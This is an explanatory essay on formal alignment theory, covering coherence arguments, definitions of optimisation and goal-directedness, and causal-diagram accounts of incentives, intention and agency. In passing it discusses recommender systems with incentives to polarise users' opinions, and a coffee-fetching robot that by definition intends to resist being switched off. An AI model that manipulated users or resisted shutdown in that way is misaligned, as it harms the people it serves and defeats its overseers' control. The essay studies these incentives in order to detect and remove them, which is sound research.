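# Causal and formal definitions of agents, incentives and power-seeking, and the forum disputes behind them

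## The forum disagreements and the language of causal models

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. Much of its early theory rests on ordinary words about minds, such as agent, goal, intention, incentive and power. According to a familiar argument, a highly capable AI system will have goals, and nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off. A system whose goals differ even slightly from human ones will therefore gather resources and resist shutdown. Whether the argument works depends on what it means to have a goal, and on whether capable systems must have one.

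Between about 2018 and 2022, people argued over these questions largely on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum (hereafter "the forums"), two linked discussion sites where much early alignment theory appeared. Over roughly the same years, researchers at DeepMind and several universities, some of them forum participants, turned parts of the argument into formal definitions and proved theorems about them. They mainly used causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of cause and effect with decisions and payoffs marked, and Markov decision processes, in which a system moves from state to state and collects rewards. They defined incentives, intentions, agents, power and corrigibility, meaning an AI system's disposition to accept correction or shutdown by its operators.

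### Whether maximising utility amounts to having a goal

An agent maximises expected utility if some function assigns a number to every outcome and the agent always takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. Coherence arguments are meant to show that any other way of choosing is wasteful. Suppose someone holding an apple will pay a penny to swap it for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. After three trades, that person has an apple again and is three pennies poorer. Forum writers argued that a superintelligence would already have fixed any such waste that people could spot, so people should expect it to look like an expected utility maximiser. Many readers went further and concluded that it would pursue some goal, with the dangers that implies.

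Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, argued in 2018 that this further step fails. A policy is a rule that gives a system's action, or the probability of each action, for every observation. For any policy that picks a definite action after every possible history of events, Shah defined a utility function U over histories and actions: U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The policy scores 1 at every step and any other policy scores less, so the policy maximises U. If an episode can end early, a system might depart from the policy to prolong the episode and collect more points, but setting U to zero for ever after the first departure removes that incentive. A system that acts at random maximises a utility function with the same value everywhere.

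One of Shah's cases is a robot that constantly twitches, as if its motors were wired to a random number generator. It will not guard its power supply or acquire spare parts. If it breaks down and stops moving, one can say afterwards that it was maximising a utility function that assigned the highest value to breaking at that moment. Nobody can exploit its preferences for money either, because it has none. Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* condenses the argument to the claim that maximising a utility function does not imply having a goal, because every behaviour maximises some utility function but not every behaviour is goal-directed.

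The best-known theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, does not fill the gap. It concerns choices between lotteries, and without uncertainty its axioms require little more than that preferences not be circular. What that rules out depends on what counts as an outcome. The fruit trader's preferences are circular if outcomes are snapshots of the world. But no theorem shows that an AI system must have preferences about snapshots, and if outcomes are whole histories, the trader may simply like histories with a lot of swapping, which is consistent.

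Fernandez accepted the argument as technically sound but thought it missed a connection between coherence and goals. Shah's U is about as long as a full list of the system's behaviour, so it explains nothing. Fernandez proposed asking instead whether a utility function gives the simplest or most efficient explanation of what a system does. (The philosopher Daniel Dennett had long defended a similar test, the intentional stance.) In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace argued for a link weaker than implication between coherence and goal-directed behaviour, which she takes to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Others on the forums objected that training which grades outcomes would soon eliminate any preference for going in circles. That is probably right for many training methods, but it adds the premise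 that the argument from coherence lacked, and does not show that the argument works without it. Shah himself expected people to build goal-directed systems, and denied only that anyone could derive this from coherence alone.

So the construction holds, and "maximises utility" predicts nothing if the utility function can be anything. Shah contrasted this with being "goal-directed", but he did not define that term and said he was leaving it to intuition.

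### Accounts of optimisation and goal-directedness

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system in physical terms, as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so if disturbed on the way. One example is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, stepping repeatedly downhill on (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the current estimate while the program is running, it continues from the new number and reaches the same answer, whereas most software would crash or print something wrong. The basin is smaller than Flint suggests. He includes every number the computer can represent, but with his step size a small negative start leads to minus the square root of two, and a start above about 22 sends the estimate towards infinity.

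The definition also applies to things that nobody programmed. Builders sealed in a chamber with their materials and a blueprint will rebuild a wall that someone removes overnight, and a tree cut off at the trunk may grow a new one. Billiard balls in motion do not qualify, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. Nor does a satellite, which stays in whatever new orbit a push gives it. Flint also considered two awkward cases from Daniel Filan, another forum writer. The first was a bottle cap, which keeps water molecules in a small region and would have counted as an optimiser under some earlier definitions. It does not count under Flint's, because the target set is no smaller than the basin and a molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to return. The second was whether the human liver is an optimiser for money, since a person cannot earn money without one. Flint replied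 that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, and that there is in general no answer to which part of such a system does the optimising.

He did accept that systems differ in how cleanly they divide into a part that optimises and a part being optimised. A robot moving a vase divides cleanly, while a tree hardly divides at all. He also proposed measuring robustness, meaning the variety and size of the disturbances a system can absorb. His remaining measure, retargetability, is whether a microscopic change can produce an equally robust system with a different target. Changing a few memory cells will make the robot carry the vase somewhere else. No comparably small change will make a ball roll to a different spot in its valley, and redirecting a tree would require editing the genes in all its cells at once.

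Flint's definition counts a ball in a valley as an optimising system, though a weak one, so his notion is far from the ordinary idea of an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that the definition leaves open which part of the system is the agent and which is its environment. It adds that retargetability does not obviously help to separate them, because intervening on almost any variable changes what eventually happens. The objection matters to anyone who needs to locate the decision-maker, though Flint thought that people should often stop looking for one.

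Richard Ngo, also in 2020, looked inside the system instead. He shared Shah's view that utility functions fit practically any behaviour, and he added that behaviour is a poor guide to the goals of a system that pursues them badly. His alternative was a list of six properties, each a matter of degree:

- self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world;
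- planning: it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones;
- consequentialism: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes;
- scale: its choices are sensitive to effects over large distances and long times;
- coherence: its parts work together towards the plan it judges best;
- flexibility: it adapts its plans when circumstances change.

A calculator probably has none of the six properties on Ngo's list. A satellite navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent, since it reroutes drivers around congestion, and a very capable language model could in principle model the world in detail without representing itself. Ngo also distinguished a system's goals from the objective its designers or evolution selected it for. Insects, for example, maintain complex colonies without understanding what a colony is for. He offered the list as a starting point, not a precise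 definition, and two people who agree on all six headings can still disagree about how much planning a given system does. Kenton and colleagues noted this room for interpretation and said that Ngo had in mind a much stronger kind of agency than they needed.

In 2021 Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman reviewed this writing, along with work from philosophy and psychology, and drew from it five tests for any proposed definition of goal-directedness. First, the set of possible goals must be narrower than the set of all utility functions. The next three tests are that a more goal-directed system should have a greater predictive advantage from being explained by its goals, adapt better to changed surroundings, and pursue goals over a longer timescale. Fifth, a goal-directed system needs only a minimal ability to reach its goal, but it should move towards that goal more efficiently as its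 goal-directedness rises.

In *Saving Time* (2021), Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote that "agency is time travel". An agent predicts what its actions would lead to and chooses among them accordingly, so in a sense the later consequence causes the earlier action. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, is a clear example. A reliable predictor fills a closed box with money only if it expects the player to take that box and leave a second one behind. The predictor acts first in physical time, yet what it does seems to depend on the player's choice. Garrabrant hoped to remove such loops by distinguishing levels of description. An abstract model of the player's choice comes before the predictor fills the box, just as an agent's model of the consequences comes before its action. The physical choice and the physical consequences come afterwards.

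Garrabrant needed a coarse description of something to come before the detailed one, and he doubted that the standard mathematics of causation could express this. In the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a coarse description is a function of the detailed one, so the arrow between them should run from detailed to coarse. The formal definitions of agents and incentives use Pearl's graphs, so the same doubt applies to them.

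### Structural causal models, interventions and influence diagrams

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each a function of its direct causes and random noise. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) writes it as a tuple ⟨E, V, F, P⟩. V contains the variables that the model explains, E contains one noise variable for each of them, F contains the functions, and P is a probability distribution over the noise variables, which are independent of one another. Drawing an arrow from every direct cause to its effect gives a causal graph, which has no loops in the paper's setting.

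Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse that stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. This choice is D. Because the floor is icy, the mouse lands in the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. Its final position is X. Cheese lies in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's utility, U, is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not. The graph is D → X → U. A mouse that always goes right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and one that always goes left gets it with probability 0.30.

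To intervene on a variable is to replace the function that sets it. Picking the mouse up and putting it in the right square replaces the function for X with a constant, which Pearl writes do(X = right). The chance of cheese is now 0.9 whatever the mouse chose. If the mouse chooses by a fair coin toss, seeing it in the right square raises the probability that it chose right from 0.5 to 0.75, but putting it there leaves that probability at 0.5. A soft intervention replaces the function with another that need not be constant. Sanding the ice is a soft intervention on X, and moving the cheese so that it is usually on the left is one on U.

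Because the model keeps the noise separate from the functions, we can also use it to work out exactly what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose the mouse chose right but slipped and landed on the left, while the cheese was on the right. If it had chosen left, with the same slip and the cheese in the same place, it would have landed on the right and eaten the cheese.

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph whose nodes are marked as decisions, utilities or chance variables. In the mouse's case, D is a decision, X a chance variable and U a utility. Utility nodes have no arrows leading out of them. Arrows into a decision show what information is available when the agent makes it. The agent supplies the decision's function, which is called the policy. (If there are several decisions, the function for each one is called a decision rule, and the policy is the whole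 collection.) Adding a policy turns the diagram, together with its other functions and noise, back into an ordinary structural causal model, in which one can calculate expected utility. An optimal policy is one that maximizes expected utility.

The mouse sees nothing before it moves, so its policy is a single number, the probability r of going right. Its expected utility is 0.30 + 0.40r, so the optimal policy is r = 1. If the mouse could smell where the cheese was, the diagram would need another chance variable for the cheese's location, with arrows to both U and D. The best policy would then be to head for the smell, which would succeed with probability 0.75.

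Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people choose well. Everitt and colleagues used them instead to predict the behaviour of machine learning systems trained to maximise some objective. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, writing for a research group on causal incentives, also brought the approach back to the forums, where they explained the causal models that underlie their work on safe AI.

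The same example shows what the language of causal models adds to Shah's dispute. Someone who has only watched the mouse go right cannot tell whether it is after the cheese or has a utility function of Shah's kind, which awards 1 for going right and nothing else. In a diagram, an arrow would run directly from D to this second utility, bypassing the mouse's position. Suppose the cheese is then moved so that it lies on the left nine times out of ten, and the mouse learns this. The mouse will switch to going left if it wants cheese, but not if it only values going right. Kenton and colleagues based their 2022 definition of an agent on this sort of adaptation. This does not refute Shah, since a critic could write a longer utility function that rewards going right in one world and left in the other. But the test is now whether behaviour changes when its consequences change, and the twitching robot's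 does not.

### What a formal definition can do to a dispute

Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. He wanted the new concept to be similar enough to the old one to take over its relevant uses, more exact, fruitful in supporting general laws and, other things being equal, simple. Similarity can give way to the other aims. Biologists, for example, stopped counting whales as fish because the narrower concept was more useful to them. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun, 2015) stresses that all four criteria are matters of degree and that a vague concept has no single correct replacement. Peter Strawson objected that replacing concepts in this way is to "change the subject". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap, he replied that many philosophical problems arise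 only from the vagueness of ordinary language, so it may not matter if the original question is lost.

Strawson's worry is relevant to alignment theory, where a theorem about an exact concept can easily be mistaken for a result about the vague one. Sometimes a definition does answer the question people were arguing about. Flint's verdict on the bottle cap is a modest example, because Filan could check the reason Flint gives without first deciding what an optimiser is. For the liver, he instead replaced the question of which part optimises with the clearer question of whether the whole system does. A definition can also move the disagreement into its assumptions. Before calculating anything, whoever draws the mouse's diagram marks D as a decision and U as what the mouse wants, and Kenton and colleagues complain that modellers often do this without much justification. Two people who disagree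 about whether the mouse is an agent will then disagree about how to draw the diagram.

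## Incentive and intention in causal influence diagrams

Once a modeller has marked one variable as the decision and another as the utility, they can ask which of the other variables the agent has reason to influence and which it has reason to react to. In their forum post *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues wrote that the answers matter for alignment because agents may have incentives to avoid correction, manipulate users or interfere with their own learning, and training schemes often shape these incentives in surprising ways.

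In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define several kinds of incentive for single-decision problems. They treat an incentive as a property of the problem, so an engineer can look for one before anyone has built a system to solve it.

### What an agent would like to control, and what it can

Decision analysts had long used a quantity called the value of control. For a variable X, it is the amount by which the agent's best achievable expected utility would rise if the agent could also choose how X behaves. It is positive when

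max over π and g of E_π[U_g] > max over π of E_π[U],

where π is a policy, g is a soft intervention on X, and U_g is the utility after that intervention. (If a diagram has several utility nodes, U stands for their sum.) Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, gives the example of a player who wins 1 for guessing how a fair coin has landed. A blind guess earns 0.5 on average. A player who could place the coin would always win, so the value of control is 0.5.

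In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) said that an agent has an "intervention incentive" on any variable with positive value of control, and they proved a test for it that needs only the graph. The test first deletes every arrow that brings the agent useless information. For example, a program that recommends how many calories to eat might see the user's step count and an estimate of distance walked that is based only on that count. The estimate adds no useful information, so the test deletes its arrow into the decision. A variable X can have positive value of control only if the reduced graph has a directed path from X to a utility node.

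The concept of an intervention incentive turned out to be too broad. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that a chess program always has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it cannot cause it. Similarly, the location of the cheese has positive value of control for the mouse on the icy floor, because fixing the cheese in the right square would raise the mouse's chance of eating from 0.70 to 0.75. But the mouse only chooses which way to walk, and walking does not move the cheese.

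The instrumental control incentive leaves such cases out. Let pa be the information that the agent has when it decides. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*, there is some decision d such that

E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E_π*[U | pa].

Here X_d is the value that X would have taken if the agent had chosen d. U_{X_d} is the utility that results when the agent makes its actual decision but X is set to X_d, with the noise held fixed. Comparing U_{X_d} with the actual utility isolates the decision's effect on utility through X, which statisticians call a natural indirect effect. The 2021 formula leaves "there is some decision d" implicit, but Carey and colleagues had stated it explicitly a year earlier, when they called the property a control incentive.

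The mouse does best by going right. If we force it to end up where choosing left would have taken it, its expected utility falls from 0.70 to 0.30. So there is an instrumental control incentive on the mouse's position, but not on the cheese's location.

A response incentive runs the other way, from the world to the decision. It exists on X if, under every optimal policy, some intervention on X would change the agent's decision in at least one setting of the noise. The graphical test is whether the reduced graph has a directed path from X to the decision. In a standard example, a university uses a program to predict applicants' grades, and the program's inputs are each applicant's gender and high school. The example assumes that race affects which school a student attends, that the school affects the student's education and so the grade, and that gender affects none of these. Gender is then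 useless for predicting the grade, so the reduced graph omits its arrow to the prediction but keeps the path from race through school. An optimal program may therefore have to respond to race, even though race is not an input, but it need not respond to gender. Everitt and colleagues connect this to counterfactual fairness, which requires that the prediction would have been the same had the applicant been of another race or gender. Every optimal policy violates this requirement for a given attribute exactly when there is a response incentive on that attribute. Withholding the high school from the program removes the incentive on race, but presumably makes the predictions less accurate. Designers sometimes want a response incentive, for instance on an instruction to shut down.

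### Why the graphical test is sound and what makes it complete

The test for an instrumental control incentive on X is whether the graph contains a directed path from the decision D through X to a utility node. If it doesn't, there is either no path from D to X or no path from X to a utility node. Without a path from D to X, the agent's choice cannot affect X, so X_d equals X, and forcing X to take the value it already has changes nothing. Without a path from X to a utility node, forcing X to take any value does not change the utility. Either way, U_{X_d} equals U in every setting of the noise, so the two expectations are equal and there is no incentive. This makes the test sound. The argument doesn't depend on the model's functions or probabilities, so it covers every model with the same graph.

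Completeness means only that, for any graph with such a path, at least one model with that graph contains the incentive. In Carey's simple construction, D is 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and everything else is set to zero. The only optimal policy chooses 1 and earns 1. If X instead takes the value it would have had under 0, that 0 passes down the path and the utility is 0. So the graph alone cannot justify a stricter test. But another model with the same graph may contain no incentive, because an arrow only shows that an influence is possible. If users click on the same things whatever they believe, a recommender gains nothing by influencing their opinions, even in a diagram with an arrow from opinions to clicks.

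If the graph is right, an engineer can rule out an incentive when the relevant path is missing, but a path that is present shows only that an incentive is possible, so the engineer has reason to check the model's probabilities and utilities.

### A recommender that shifts opinions

The designers of a content recommender want it to match posts to each user's interests. They do not want it to polarise users to make their clicks more predictable. In the diagram, the choice of post affects the user's later opinion, and both the post and that opinion affect clicks, which are the system's utility.

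In an example with invented numbers, a neutral post leaves the user's opinion unchanged and gets 0.4 clicks on average, whatever that opinion is. A polarising post shifts the opinion and gets 0.7 clicks on average, but would get 0.3 if the opinion had not shifted. The optimal policy is to show the polarising post. The test for an instrumental control incentive on opinion keeps that post but sets the opinion to what it would have been under another decision d. If d is the neutral post, the user keeps the original opinion and expected clicks fall from 0.7 to 0.3. Because expected clicks change, the incentive is present.

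Value of control gives a different answer with these numbers. If the recommender could set the user's opinion directly, its best option would be to choose the shifted opinion and show the polarising post. This again earns 0.7, so the value of control is zero. An agent that already gets what it wants from a variable gains nothing from further control of it. The 2019 definition therefore misses an incentive here, although the complaint against it was that it counted too many.

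To remove the incentive, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the number of clicks predicted for the user as he or she originally was, instead of for real clicks. Influenced opinion then has no arrow to the utility, so the path is broken. In the invented case, the polarising post now scores 0.3 and the neutral post 0.4, so the optimal policy shows the neutral post. Forcing the user's opinion to shift would leave the score at 0.4. The system still has an instrumental control incentive on the predicted clicks, which makes it choose posts that people like. All this assumes that the prediction is really about the original user.

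Carey later drew the redesign differently, with a reward for the clicks a user would make after seeing only posts that change nobody's mind. Nobody can observe those clicks, because the user has seen the real posts instead, and experiments alone cannot recover them. Carey cites work by Micah Carroll and co-authors showing that, under certain assumptions, one can infer them from how users' behaviour changes over long sequences of interaction.

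The redesign removes a reason to shift opinions but does not prevent a shift. If the example included a third post, an amusing one that the original user would click with probability 0.5 and that happens to polarise people, the redesigned system would show it, and opinions would shift as a side effect. Carey introduced the impact incentive to cover variables that an agent will affect under optimal behaviour, whether or not it gains anything by doing so. Designs of this kind make the system act as though it could not influence some delicate variable, and Carey's thesis leaves open when such variables are robust enough to withstand unintended influence.

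An instrumental control incentive can exist even where the optimal policy leaves the variable alone, because the formula uses "≠", which counts losses as well as gains. In a variant of the example, a polarising post gets only 0.35 clicks even from a user whose opinion has shifted, while a neutral post gets 0.4 from the original user and 0.2 from a shifted one. The optimal recommender therefore shows neutral posts. If the user's opinion were what a polarising post would have made it, clicks would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, so there is still an instrumental control incentive on opinion. It would be wrong to read this "incentive to control opinion" as an "incentive to manipulate".

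### The limits of the 2021 definitions

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover one decision, assume a known graph and do not measure how strong an incentive is. In the example, the formula would treat a difference between 0.699 and 0.7 the same way as the difference between 0.3 and 0.7, although few designers would worry about the smaller one.

A diagram with one decision can still model behaviour over many steps, because a modeller can treat the choice of an entire policy as a single decision. But this hides what the agent has reason to do at each step. The theory for diagrams with several decisions is less developed. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt proved the first complete graphical test for them in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*. The test concerns only the value of observing a variable, and it covers a class of diagrams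 that includes all those in which the agent remembers everything it has seen and done. Carey outlines how the other incentives might extend to several decisions.

The most serious assumption is that the causal graph is known. If the modeller forgets that posts affect opinions and leaves out that arrow, the test will pass a recommender that manipulates its users. More data about behaviour will not always correct the mistake, because some incentives can only be inferred from a causal model, as Everitt, Fox and colleagues report in *Incentives from a causal perspective*.

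### Intention as the reason for a choice

An incentive concerns what optimal policies have in common, so we cannot infer from it why a particular system did what it did, which often matters for blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that someone who takes an action intends an outcome if they would not have taken the action had it made no difference to that outcome. Suppose Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, while Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Louis would not have planted the bomb if it could not affect Rufus, but he would have planted it whether or not it affected Sibella. He therefore intended to kill Rufus but not Sibella, although he may well deserve blame for both deaths.

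The simple idea fails if Louis wants them both dead and either death would be reason enough. Take away the bomb's effect on Rufus and he still plants it for Sibella's sake, and the other way round, so it seems that he intended neither death. The definition therefore looks at sets of variables. An agent intends to affect X by doing a if there is a set Y containing X such that

E[u(a)] ≤ max over a′ of E[u(a′, with Y fixed as it would be under a)],

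and no smaller part of Y is enough. In words, once Y is guaranteed to turn out as it would under a, some other action a′ becomes at least as good. For Louis, Y is the pair of deaths. The requirement that Y contain nothing superfluous keeps side effects out.

The alternatives a′ come from a reference set that the modeller chooses, and this choice can change which outcomes count as intended. Daniel, a philanthropist, gets one unit of utility for each school or clinic he supports and loses one unit to overhead. He picks a programme that supports five schools and four clinics, for a utility of 8, over one that supports two schools and five clinics, for a utility of 6. When the alternative is the second programme, guaranteeing the five schools is enough to make him switch, since he would then get 9, so the definition implies that he intended to support only the schools. When the alternative is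 doing nothing, he would forgo the programme only if both the schools and the clinics were guaranteed, so the definition implies that he intended to support both.

Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on which variables the model contains. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit a man and stop. If "the trolley hits the man" and "the man dies" are separate variables, whoever diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death. If a single variable stands for both, they intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this, and think the single variable is appropriate for someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. That is a reasonable answer for people, but it means we need to know how an AI system divides the world into variables before we can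 say what it intended.

For an agent to intend to bring about an outcome, and not just to affect a variable, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) also require that the outcome be the best the agent thought possible. A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death if the patient dies. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) found a fault in this definition. Their example is a recommender that is rewarded when a user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the system but one it cannot influence. Under the 2018 definition, the recommender intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep.

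Ward and colleagues repair it by asking which outcomes the agent intended in which settings of the noise. An agent with policy π intends the outcomes of a set of variables Y, in a set of settings W, if there is an alternative policy π̂ such that

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y fixed in the settings W as it would be under π],

and nothing in Y or W is superfluous. In the settings where the user falls asleep, the outcome is the same under every policy, so fixing it achieves nothing and those settings drop out. The probabilities and utilities come from the agent's own model of the world. A man on his way to murder his uncle who accidentally runs over a pedestrian did not intend to kill his uncle, even if the pedestrian turns out to be his uncle.

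Lawyers call this direct intent. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would be no less keen to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. The formal definition excludes even the nearly certain side effects of what a person directly intends. Some legal standards count them as intended, so that someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money is guilty of murdering the passengers.

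Intention and instrumental control incentives have the same graphical criterion. An agent can intend an outcome of X only if there is a directed path from its decision through X to its utility, and for any graph with such a path, there is a model in which the agent intends an outcome of X. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that their notion captures instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as means to something else. In their example, a robot that fetches coffee intends to acquire the beans, because it could skip acquiring them if they were certain to arrive anyway. For the same reason, it intends to resist being switched off.

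Although incentive and intention share a test, they do not agree in every model. In the recommender example, there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion, and the polarising post would have earned only 0.3 clicks without shifting it. Yet by the definition, the system that showed this post did not intend the shift. If the shift were guaranteed and the system showed the neutral post instead, it would get 0.4 clicks, well short of 0.7, so the shift alone does not make the alternative as good. The shift cannot count as part of a larger set either, because the neutral post gets 0.4 clicks whatever the user's opinion, so including the shift would always be superfluous.

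Suppose the system now chooses two posts in advance, and a post's effect on opinion comes too late for its own clicks but in time for the next post's. Two polarising posts earn 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0, two neutral posts earn 0.8, and one of each earns 0.7 in either order, so the system shows two polarising posts. If the shift were certain to happen anyway, a neutral post followed by a polarising one would earn more, 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1, so this time the system did intend the shift. The result changes because the system now has a way to exploit the shift without causing it. The definition also handles the coffee robot well, because the robot can skip the steps of its plan one by one. The definition can miss the means when a single act both causes a change and exploits it.

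Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had met a related problem, which they credit to Sander Beckers. A student loses 1 unit of utility by studying, but studying leads to good grades, worth 10, and the grades lead to a job, worth another 10. Guaranteeing the grades also guarantees the job, so the job is superfluous and the student apparently does not intend to get it. They solved this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring, which separates the value of the grades from their use as a means. This works, but a modeller would think to add the variable only if they already knew what the student wanted.

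### Reading intention from behaviour

An AI system's beliefs are hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. It treats the system as a mapping from interventions on its environment to policies. The system intended certain outcomes if guaranteeing them makes it switch to an alternative policy, again provided that none of them is superfluous. This definition needs no utility function. It agrees with the definition based on beliefs and utilities if the system chooses an optimal policy under every intervention and departs from the alternative policy only when it gains by doing so.

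Ward and colleagues apply this test of intention to CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, and the trained agent ran to the far right even when experimenters put a coin directly in front of it. Getting the coin made no difference to its policy, so by this test it did not intend to get the coin. Ward and colleagues add that they could not feasibly check every possible set of outcomes, so strictly this result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own. Agents trained with coins in varied places did stop for one and pass the test.

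Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023, in a handful of conversations. When a user asked whether someone who may be having a heart attack should chew aspirin, the model urged the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that it had intended the user to get medical attention. In another conversation, the model had instructions to make the user say "banana". It stopped once the user said it, but carried on when the user said "apple".

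In a third case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or it may have known all along and weighed helpfulness against harm differently once he named it. The explanations differ on whether the model intended to teach him, and its behaviour is consistent with both.

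The difficulty goes beyond that one conversation, because the definition depends on whether the system's policy changes, and a system can act differently without changing its policy. A thermostat that switches off because somebody has lit a fire is still following the same rule. A language model receives the news about the ambulance as part of its prompt, so one could equally say that it has a single fixed rule for turning prompts into replies, and that the experiment shows its output for two different prompts. Ward and colleagues concede that it is unclear how far "agent" and "policy" apply to language models. For their demonstrations, they assume that a reply with a different meaning amounts to a different policy.

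### What it could mean for a system to be "trying"

Forum writers often describe dangerous systems as "trying" to do something, and researchers wary of the word have hedged it. Ward and colleagues quote a paper on manipulation in which a system acts "as if it were pursuing an incentive", and object that the phrase is unclear. Both formal notions, incentive and intention, could be what people mean by "trying". Carey presents the instrumental control incentive as an attempt to capture an agent's incentive to "try" to influence something, while Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe their minimal set of variables as what the agent "is trying to affect".

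Intention is closer than incentive to what people ordinarily mean by trying to do something. A badly trained recommender that picks posts at random faces the same instrumental control incentive as an optimal one, because the incentive is a property of the task, but nobody would say that it is trying to change anyone's opinion. A system can also try to do something for which there is no incentive, if it wrongly believes that its posts change people's minds. Judging intention by the system's own model gives the right answer in both cases. Incentives are still more useful to an engineer choosing between designs, who has no system to examine yet and wants to know what a capable one would have reason to do.

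Neither notion settles Shah's dispute about utility and goals. Under one of his constructed utility functions, which reward the agent only for its action, there can be no instrumental control incentive on resources, opinions or an off switch. If the same behaviour is modelled with a utility that depends on what happens in the world, these incentives can appear. The theorems establish which incentives are possible for a given utility, so they won't persuade anyone who thinks the wrong utility was chosen. The behavioural definition of intention is better suited to the dispute because it doesn't need a utility function, and under it Shah's twitching robot intends nothing.

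## The causal definition of an agent and the 2022 discovery algorithm

To look for an incentive in a causal influence diagram, a researcher must first label one variable as the decision and another as the utility. If the labels are wrong, the conclusions drawn from them may be wrong too. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) ask how a researcher could know that such a diagram accurately describes a training setup, and they propose determining the labels by experiment.

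The experiments rely on a definition of an agent as, roughly, a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set another price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as any rock could, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. They took the idea from Dennett, who held that agents act for reasons.

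Since the definition concerns what a system would do in other circumstances, watching what it actually does is not enough to apply it. (An earlier definition by Laurent Orseau and co-authors, based on how well an objective compresses a description of behaviour, uses only actual behaviour, and Kenton and colleagues think it could mistake the rock for an agent.)

### Mechanism variables

In the example of the mouse on the icy floor, the graph was D → X → U. The mouse's choice (D) affects its position (X), which affects whether it gets the cheese (U). The slipperiness of the floor and the usual location of the cheese were numbers that did not appear in the graph. Kenton and colleagues turn them into variables. They call the ordinary variables object-level variables and pair each with exactly one mechanism variable, which represents how the object-level variable depends on its direct causes.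 Mechanism variables are written with a tilde. X̃ is the probability p that the mouse lands in the square it chose, Ũ is the probability q that the cheese is on the right, and D̃ is the mouse's decision rule.

Each mechanism variable has an arrow to the ordinary variable it governs. Arrows can also connect mechanism variables, such as one from Ũ to D̃ if the mouse changes its rule when the cheese moves. The graph with all these variables and arrows is a mechanised causal graph.

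Researchers who study causation usually assume that such arrows do not exist. For example, one country may be more mountainous than another, but the physical law relating air temperature to altitude is the same in both. Decision rules are different because agents revise them when other things change. The arrows can form loops, as when two firms each set prices based on the other's pricing rule. Kenton and colleagues allow loops among the mechanisms but not among the ordinary variables.

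The construction comes from game theory. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) added mechanism variables to diagrams in which the modeller has already labelled every agent's decisions and utilities. The modeller must also supply a "rationality relation" for each decision, which lists the decision rules an agent might adopt given the mechanisms it responds to. These are usually the rules with the highest expected utility, but the relation could also describe an agent that settles for nearly the best rule or picks the worst. The choice of relation affects which arrows appear in the graph. In an example about a worker and a firm's hiring system, one arrow between mechanisms is present if each side only has to respond best to the other, but absent under the stricter standard of rationality that Kenton and colleagues use. Kenton and colleagues kept the mechanism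 variables, removed the decision and utility labels, and asked whether experiments could recover those labels.

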